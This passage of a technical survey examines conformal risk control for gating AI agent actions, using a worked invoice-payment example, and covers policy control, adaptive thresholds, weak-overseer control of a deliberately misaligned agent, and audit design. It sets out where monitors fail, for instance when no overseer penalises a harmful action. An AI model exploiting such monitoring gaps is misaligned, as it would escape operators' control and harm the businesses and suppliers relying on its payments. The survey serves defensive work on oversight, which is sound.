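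The target for accepted-failure risk was again 0.08. After the change, a gate calibrated on the final answer had a risk of 0.355, as expected, since it cannot detect upstream errors. Calibrating on the whole run with a fixed threshold still gave a risk of 0.229. A simpler gate based on the request and the retrieval had a lower risk, 0.145, so a fuller score did not protect against an outdated threshold. Only the full method, with reweighting and a penalty for a low effective sample size, met the target, with a risk of 0.055, but it stopped 86.4% of tasks.

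The 0.055 is a share of all tasks, not of accepted ones. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the changed tasks, so at most 8.6% could succeed end to end. The gate accepted 13.6% of tasks. If only 5.5% of those had failed, about 12.9% of all tasks would have been accepted successes, which is more than the 8.6% maximum.

About 40% of accepted runs (0.055 divided by 0.136) therefore contained a failed step. Users would have received answers from these runs while the operator correctly reported that the risk was below the 8% target. For the final-answer gate, the same calculation gives 81%.

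The full method still separated successful runs from failed ones well. It accepted successes in about 8.1% of tasks, out of a possible 8.6%. The high intervention rate was mostly unavoidable, because 91.4% of runs failed and even a perfect score would have had to stop 83.4% of runs to meet the target. With that failure rate, the agent was hardly worth running under any gate.

The drift theorem doesn't explain this result. With 20 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, for example, ε at the reported effective sample size of 321 is about 9.1%, which alone exceeds the target. The experiment shows that the method worked under one severe change of a kind its score could detect, since a broken retriever usually returns poor matches. In another test, where the fixed whole-run gate's risk was already far below the target, reweighting and the penalty made little difference. They lowered the risk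 from 0.4% to 0.2% and raised the intervention rate from 87.0% to 90.4%.

### When the operator makes the change

The problem is much easier when the change comes from the agent's own behaviour and the operator controls it, because the operator can then calculate the weights instead of guessing them from similarity. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), an operator has an old policy with acceptable risk and a new one trained to perform better, and wants to know how far to move towards the new one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the operator can calculate how likely each policy was to take any recorded action and use those probabilities to get the weights.

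Suppose the invoice agent can read a contract either from the archive, which leads to a wrong payment 3% of the time, or from a faster stored copy, which leads to one 13% of the time. The old policy uses the copy in 10% of runs, so its failure risk is 4%. The new policy uses it in 40% of runs. To estimate the new policy's risk from old runs, the company weights each run by the new probability of its action divided by the old probability. Runs that used the copy get a weight of 4, and the others get a weight of 2/3. The weighted risk is 7%, which the company learns before the new policy makes any payments.

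The method keeps the new policy but limits how far it can depart from the old one. It caps the probability of each action at β times its old probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, β = 1.5 limits the probability of using the copy to 0.15, while the archive keeps its new probability of 0.60. After rescaling, the agent uses the copy in 20% of runs and its risk is exactly 5%. The resulting policy ranges from the old one, when β is small enough, to the unchanged new one, when β is very large.

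To do this, the system has the new policy propose an action, rejects some proposals at random, and asks for a new proposal after each rejection. In this example, it would accept every proposal to use the archive and 37.5% of proposals to use the copy.

The company wouldn't know the 3% and 13% in advance, so it has to choose β from audited runs. The method starts with the smallest candidate and moves up as long as the weighted risk stays within the target. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the risk calculation includes the next run at the maximum loss, here with the largest weight that run could have. The method stops at the first candidate that fails and uses the one before it, even if a later one would pass, because the risk may not always rise with β.

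Prinster and colleagues prove that for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected risk is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α)·ε.

Unlike the ε in the drift bound, this ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if a different past case were left out of the data. With a 5% target and ε = 1%, the limit is just under 6%. The proof requires exact weights, which take too long to compute when the data come from several earlier policies. In practice, the method treats those policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

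#### Results

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two kinds of task. In the first, a program chose which records to learn from next, and some records were off limits. The three datasets covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the program's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the restriction.

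The second task was to design sequences that score well on artificial test functions, which imitate the search for useful biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences, some of them infeasible, and learned from the results. The infeasible share soon rose above 80% without control, but with control the operator could set it through α. Moderate control also improved the designs slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The improvement occurred only at targets above 60%, which would be of little use for payments.

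The paper also extends conformal risk control to losses that can rise or fall as a rule becomes more cautious. In a test on medical questions, the extended method removed doubtful claims from a model's answers. On average over 25 random splits, the share of remaining claims that were false was at or below every target tested. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did. The agent's policy doesn't change in this experiment, so the results are evidence for the extension but not for policy control.

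#### What the operator still has to assume

The weights correct only for changes in what the agent chooses to do. Prinster and colleagues assume that the same action in the same situation still has the same consequences, and that the mix of requests is stable. If the mix starts to shift, they advise recalibrating or tolerating some excess risk.

The method also needs both policies' probabilities for each action. A company that runs its own model can calculate these, but one that rents a model through an API may not have access to them, and won't for a model the provider has withdrawn. In such cases, Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio of the probabilities from data, which reintroduces some guesswork.

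Even with full access, the capped policy can never use a tool that the old agent never used, because the cap is a multiple of the old agent's probability of using it, which is zero. The operator would first have to try the tool in a small share of runs and audit the results.

If the currency tool breaks while the agent's policy stays the same, every weight is 1, so the risk estimated from the old runs does not change. Only audits of current payments would reveal the fault, and the company could then correct the threshold as audit results arrive.

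## Updating the threshold from deployment feedback

If the invoice company keeps auditing payments after deployment, it can adjust the threshold as the results come in. The simplest way to do this is *adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. After each audited run, the operator sets

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − ℓₜ).

Here ℓₜ is 1 if the gate accepted run t and the run failed, and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how far the threshold moves after each run. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, each accepted failure lowers the threshold by 0.0095, and every other run raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen other runs cancel out one accepted failure, so the threshold settles only when one run in 20 is an accepted failure.

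The rule does not require a model of what has changed. With the faulty currency tool, the audits would show more wrong payments, and the rule would respond to that increase. Reweighting old runs cannot correct for this fault.

### An average over the long run

Adding up the first T updates cancels all the thresholds in between and leaves

λ_T − λ₀ = γ(αT − Σℓₜ).

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives the average accepted loss:

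(1/T) Σℓₜ = α + (λ₀ − λ_T)/(γT).

The threshold can't fall much below zero, because the gate then stops every run and no accepted failure can lower it further. If the company starts at 0.6 with γ = 0.01, its accepted failures can therefore average at most about 11% over the first 1,000 invoices and 5.6% over the first 10,000. These limits hold no matter how the users, tools or model change, and even if the risk score is worthless. They also hold if the threshold is capped at 1. The company should cap it, because a long series of sound payments would otherwise push the threshold far above 1 and delay the response to a later fault.

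The rule doesn't limit the risk in any given week. Nineteen weeks without errors and one in which every payment is wrong also average 5%. The rule can make the bad week worse, because weeks with few errors raise the threshold until the gate accepts everything. If every payment then went wrong but had a score near zero, about 105 wrong payments would go out before the gate closed. With γ = 0.1, only 11 would go out, but each accepted failure would lower the threshold by almost 0.1, so the gate would swing between accepting too much and too little.

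The average also covers all runs, including stopped ones, so the failure rate among accepted payments can be much higher.

### Tests of adaptive thresholds

Kotte tested the rule on gradual change by ordering each dataset (news articles by publication date, for example), calibrating on the first 60% and testing on the rest. The fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations, and the adaptive one in 1. In another test, Kotte repeated difficult cases so that they appeared up to three times as often. Violations rose from 8% to 56% with the fixed threshold and stayed below 12% with the adaptive one.

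Neither the fixed threshold nor the adaptive rule reliably met the target of at most 10% error among accepted outputs when the dataset changed. Kotte calibrated on news and deployed on social media or Wikipedia, or calibrated on trivia and deployed on questions from Google searches. The models' error on the new data was between 40% and 84%. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, and so did the adaptive rule at each of seven step sizes. In the few cases that met the target, the methods accepted almost no outputs.

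These results are weaker evidence against adaptation than they seem, because the printed algorithm has a sign error. Kotte's gate accepts outputs whose *reliability* score is at least λ, so λ should rise after a failure. The printed update lowers it, so every accepted failure loosens the gate. The results fit this error. With γ = 0.01, the adaptive gate accepted between 49% and 99% of outputs in 11 of the 16 cases, and the rate of accepted errors over all outputs averaged roughly 29% to 67%. In the other five cases, the gate accepted at most 25% of outputs, and the error rate averaged below 4%. A working rule would have kept the error rate near 10% unless the threshold reached its limit.

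A corrected rule would probably still have missed the target, because it would have kept accepted errors near 10% of all outputs, whereas the target applied only to accepted outputs. The improvement under gradual change may also be misleading. If that test used the same faulty update, violations may have fallen because the gate stopped accepting outputs.

In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu used adaptive conformal inference to forecast the quality scores of 50 agents from 18 signals collected hourly. The forecast intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases, then narrowed. The method widens an interval only after forecasts have missed. A missed quality forecast does little harm, but in a payment system the misses are wrong payments. An operator who knows when a new model will arrive can lower the threshold beforehand.

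Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same feedback to control a strong agent with weaker overseers. The agent rates each possible action by how useful it is. Each overseer, which may be a smaller model or a simple rule, scores the action and a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores, and the system picks the action with the highest

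usefulness − λ × penalty.

Here λ measures caution, so it rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a harmless one. Suppose paying an invoice has a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 4, and holding it for a person to review has a usefulness of 2 and no penalty. The agent pays as long as λ is below 2.

Overman and Bayati tested this on a version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench with a deliberately misaligned agent, and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that records ethical violations. Violation rates closely matched the targets in both. The guarantee again covers only the long-run average, and it requires that enough caution makes the agent's actions safe. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the penalty is zero and no amount of caution can block the action. This would happen with a payment based on last year's contract if no overseer checked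 the contract.

### One bet for each threshold

A long-run average is of little use to an operator whose contract limits failures at every moment. Khosravi and Huo give the example of a hospital that updates its question-answering model every week and can allow at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check. Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, requires evidence that a threshold is safe before the gate can use it.

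The method runs a separate bet for each candidate threshold. The alarm described earlier bets that failures exceed the target, whereas these bets are that failures are *below* it. Each bet starts with a value of 1. Whenever a run scores at or below the threshold, the method multiplies the value by

1 + b(α − Y),

where Y is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bet. With a 5% target and b = 0.5, a success multiplies the value by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If the threshold's true failure rate is always at least 5%, the value can't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it rarely becomes large. Once the value reaches a set level, the method certifies the threshold. The gate uses the highest certified threshold and stops everything if there is none.

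With five candidate thresholds and δ = 10%, that level is 100. The invoice company could start with its 999 audited runs. At a threshold of 0.2, 490 payments were right and 10 were wrong, so the bet ends at 1.025⁴⁹⁰ × 0.525¹⁰, or about 286, which is above 100, and the threshold passes. At 0.4, 672 were right and 28 were wrong, so the bet ends at only 0.23. The gate would start at 0.2 and move up to 0.4 only if later audits went much better.

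At strict targets, the size of the bet strongly affects how many runs a new certificate takes. Khosravi and Huo's formula sets the bet at about 0.03 for a 5% target and a 2% failure rate. By this calculation, a new certificate would take about 4,700 low-scoring runs at that bet, compared with about 400 at b = 0.5. Their proof allows any bet up to 1/(1 − α) that doesn't depend on the current outcome, so an operator can safely bet more.

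The resulting guarantee covers the failure rate among released outputs. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this rate never exceeds

α + an allowance for drift + a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√N,

where N is the number of outputs released so far. Some margin is unavoidable, because the first released output may fail and make the rate 100%. Khosravi and Huo don't specify the constants in it. If the main one were 1, the margin would be about 20 percentage points after 100 outputs and 2 points after 10,000, so the early protection is weak.

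#### What the certificates assume

The method needs a checker that scores every output, including the stopped ones, and the guarantee covers only failures as the checker defines them. It also assumes that failure rates don't fall as the threshold rises, and that a certified threshold stays safe.

The simplest version never withdraws a certificate. If the currency tool broke, the company's threshold of 0.2 would remain certified and the gate would keep using it. A second version divides the stream into periods and withdraws all certificates at the start of each one, so it only requires drift to be limited within a period. Khosravi and Huo suggest periods of 1,000 to 2,000 runs, or 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly, and estimate that recertifying a threshold takes about 100 to 400 runs. With short periods, the agent could spend most of its time waiting for a certificate. The method also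 requires more evidence in each new period, to limit the total chance of a false certificate. By the tenth period, a threshold needs about twice as many clean runs as in the first.

#### Results across streams

Khosravi and Huo replayed eight sets of questions in random order at six targets, producing 480 streams. They generally counted a violation if the running failure rate crossed the target after the first 500 accepted outputs. Conformal Selective Acting had no violations. At one selected target for each question set, it released between 29% and 72% of outputs. But each stream repeated the same questions in shuffled order, so these tests involved little change over time.

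In five live tests, they retrained the model between rounds on its own correct answers. There were again no violations in 100 replays, and the method released more than half of the outputs at targets between 15% and 40%. But in the mathematics test, they counted a violation only if the rate exceeded the target plus the theorem's margin. At a target of 40%, the running failure rate reached 57.7% in one replay without counting as a violation.

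The hardest test used 16 settings with questions in adversarial order, such as easy ones first. Conformal Selective Acting had no violations in 160 streams, while ordinary conformal risk control had violations in 36 and adaptive conformal inference in 135. The comparison with adaptive conformal inference is harsh, since that method isn't designed to limit this rate at every moment.

Conformal Selective Acting also released no outputs in nine of the 16 settings, although the paper says it kept releasing outputs in all of them. Eight of those nine combined medical exam questions with targets of 5% or 10%, and at those targets the method had released nothing even when the questions came in random order. The model and its score probably could not meet those targets.

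### Recalibrating as audits accumulate

The company could also rerun the ordinary calibration after every new audit, but each rerun is another chance to set the threshold too high. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, prove that with the usual corrections the true risk will eventually exceed the target, and will do so repeatedly, even if conditions stay the same.

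Their remedy is a safety margin that holds for every calibration set size n at once. The gate uses the highest threshold at which the recorded accepted-failure rate is at most α minus the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accepted-failure risk then stays at or below α however often the company recalibrates. The margin shrinks roughly like √(log log n / n), and Hultberg and colleagues prove that no correction of this form can shrink faster and keep the guarantee.

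With a 5% target and δ = 10%, the formula gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points at 999 runs. The company may then accept at most 26 of the past failures, compared with 40 for a single calibration with 90% confidence and 49 for a guarantee on average. Its threshold of 0.4 fails because it would have accepted 28. If the company commits in advance not to use the threshold until it has 999 audits, the limit rises to 33 and 0.4 passes.

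This method assumes that all runs come independently from one unchanging population, so it protects against chance variation but not against a tool that breaks. Hultberg and colleagues extend it to a changed population, but the operator must know exactly how much more or less likely each kind of case has become.

### When stopped runs have no recorded outcome

In live use, the company may learn the outcomes of accepted payments only. When the gate stops a payment, a reviewer issues a new one, and nobody records whether the agent's version was right. Kotte proves that if conditions can change arbitrarily, no method with such feedback can guarantee that the failure rate among accepted runs always stays within the target, unless it accepts nothing. The method has to decide before it sees the outcome, so an adversary can make the first accepted run fail, which puts the failure rate at 100%.

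Kotte's proof does not depend on missing outcomes. Even if a checker had scored every earlier run, the adversary could still make the first accepted run fail, so full feedback is not the solution Kotte presents it as. Kotte's full-feedback monitor has a weaker guarantee. For each threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the average failure risk of the past runs that the threshold would have accepted, and it accepts new runs only at thresholds where this limit is within the target. A sudden change can still make the next run much riskier than the past average.

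This monitor had no violations on the 16 transfers where the other methods missed the target 14 times. However, it intervened on an average of 100% of runs, to the nearest percent, which left few or no accepted runs that could violate the limit. It did better on easier streams. At a 10% target, it accepted 65% of one model's structured records, with no errors. At a 40% target, it accepted 97% of another set of outputs, with an error rate of about 26%.

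The outcomes of accepted payments are enough to show when the company should lower the threshold, but it needs evidence about stopped payments to tell when raising the threshold would be safe. Suppose a better model cuts the failure rate of payments with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 from 17.5% to 1%. A gate with a threshold of 0.4 stops all of these payments, so without verdicts on them, the company's records won't show the improvement.

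### Designing the audits

#### Random checks of accepted runs

The company needs to audit a random sample of accepted payments. Supplier complaints can't replace this audit, because a supplier who is overpaid by 4% has little reason to complain. Software should draw the sample after the gate has decided, so that neither the agent nor the gate can treat audited payments differently.

The company may audit large payments more often if it records each payment's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. An audited payment that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times. Khosravi and Huo use such weights in a version of their method that checks only some outputs. In a mathematics test with a 40% target, checking a random tenth of outputs instead of all of them delayed the first certificate from about run 70 to run 705. The share of outputs released fell from 93% to 47%,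 and the early record became less reliable, with six of 20 streams in violation instead of one.

#### Verdicts on payments that never went out

When the layer stops a run, someone has to judge whether the agent's action would have been wrong. If the agent had finished its work and was waiting to pay, an accountant can compare the proposed amount with the contract. The accountant should record this verdict before correcting the payment, because the corrected payment shows only whether the accountant got it right.

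If the gate stopped the agent halfway, the company can let the agent finish in a test copy of the company's systems. Otherwise, the company can count the run as a failure. Counting it this way is cautious because it can only delay a certificate, but it may keep the gate stricter than necessary for a long time.

The company could also release a small random share of the payments that the gate would normally stop. At a threshold of 0.6, releasing 2% of them would raise the accepted-failure risk by about 0.14 percentage points, because two in five of those payments are wrong. The information gained may justify that risk when payments are small and recoverable, but an operator shouldn't run the same experiment with database deletions.

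#### Results that arrive late

Suppose the company handles 50 invoices a day and each audit takes 30 days. It will decide on 1,500 invoices before the first audit result comes back. If the currency tool breaks on the first day and raises the accepted-failure risk to 9.8%, about 147 wrong payments will go out in that time, twice the usual number.

The delay also weakens the long-run limit, because the adaptive rule can't respond to failures that haven't been reported yet. Up to 1,500 extra failures could get through before the threshold adjusts, which would raise the worst-case average over the first 10,000 invoices from 5.6% to 20.6%. Khosravi and Huo allow late results as long as each update uses only outputs that the checker has already scored. But a certificate based on month-old payments is evidence about the agent and tools as they were when those payments were made.

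A limit on volume helps no matter what has changed. If the gate may accept only 200 payments between batches of audit results, at most 200 wrong payments can go out in that time.

#### Withdrawing and restoring autonomy

The company also needs to decide in advance when the agent must stop making payments without approval. It should require approval whenever there is a new version of the model, prompt or tools, or a new group of suppliers, even if no failures have appeared. It should also require approval when the alarm on accepted failures goes off or there is a backlog of overdue audits. The agent can then keep preparing payments while a person approves each one and an accountant records whether the agent's proposal was right.

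The company should restore autonomy only when a threshold passes on the new runs alone. The bets have to restart at 1, because results from the old model could otherwise certify a worse one. If the new agent fails as often as the old one, a bet of 0.5 would need about 400 low-scoring payments to certify the threshold of 0.2. Half of all invoices score that low, so certification would take about 800 invoices, or 16 working days. Even with no failures, it would take more than seven working days. During that time reviewers would see every payment instead of about one in five, which may make them less attentive.

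If the company switched models every month, the agent would spend most of its time under full review. The company could shorten each review period by testing each new model on archived invoices with known correct sums, together with the contracts and exchange rates of the time. This would show how the model handles the documents but wouldn't reveal a fault in a live tool, so the first payments after the switch would still need close auditing.
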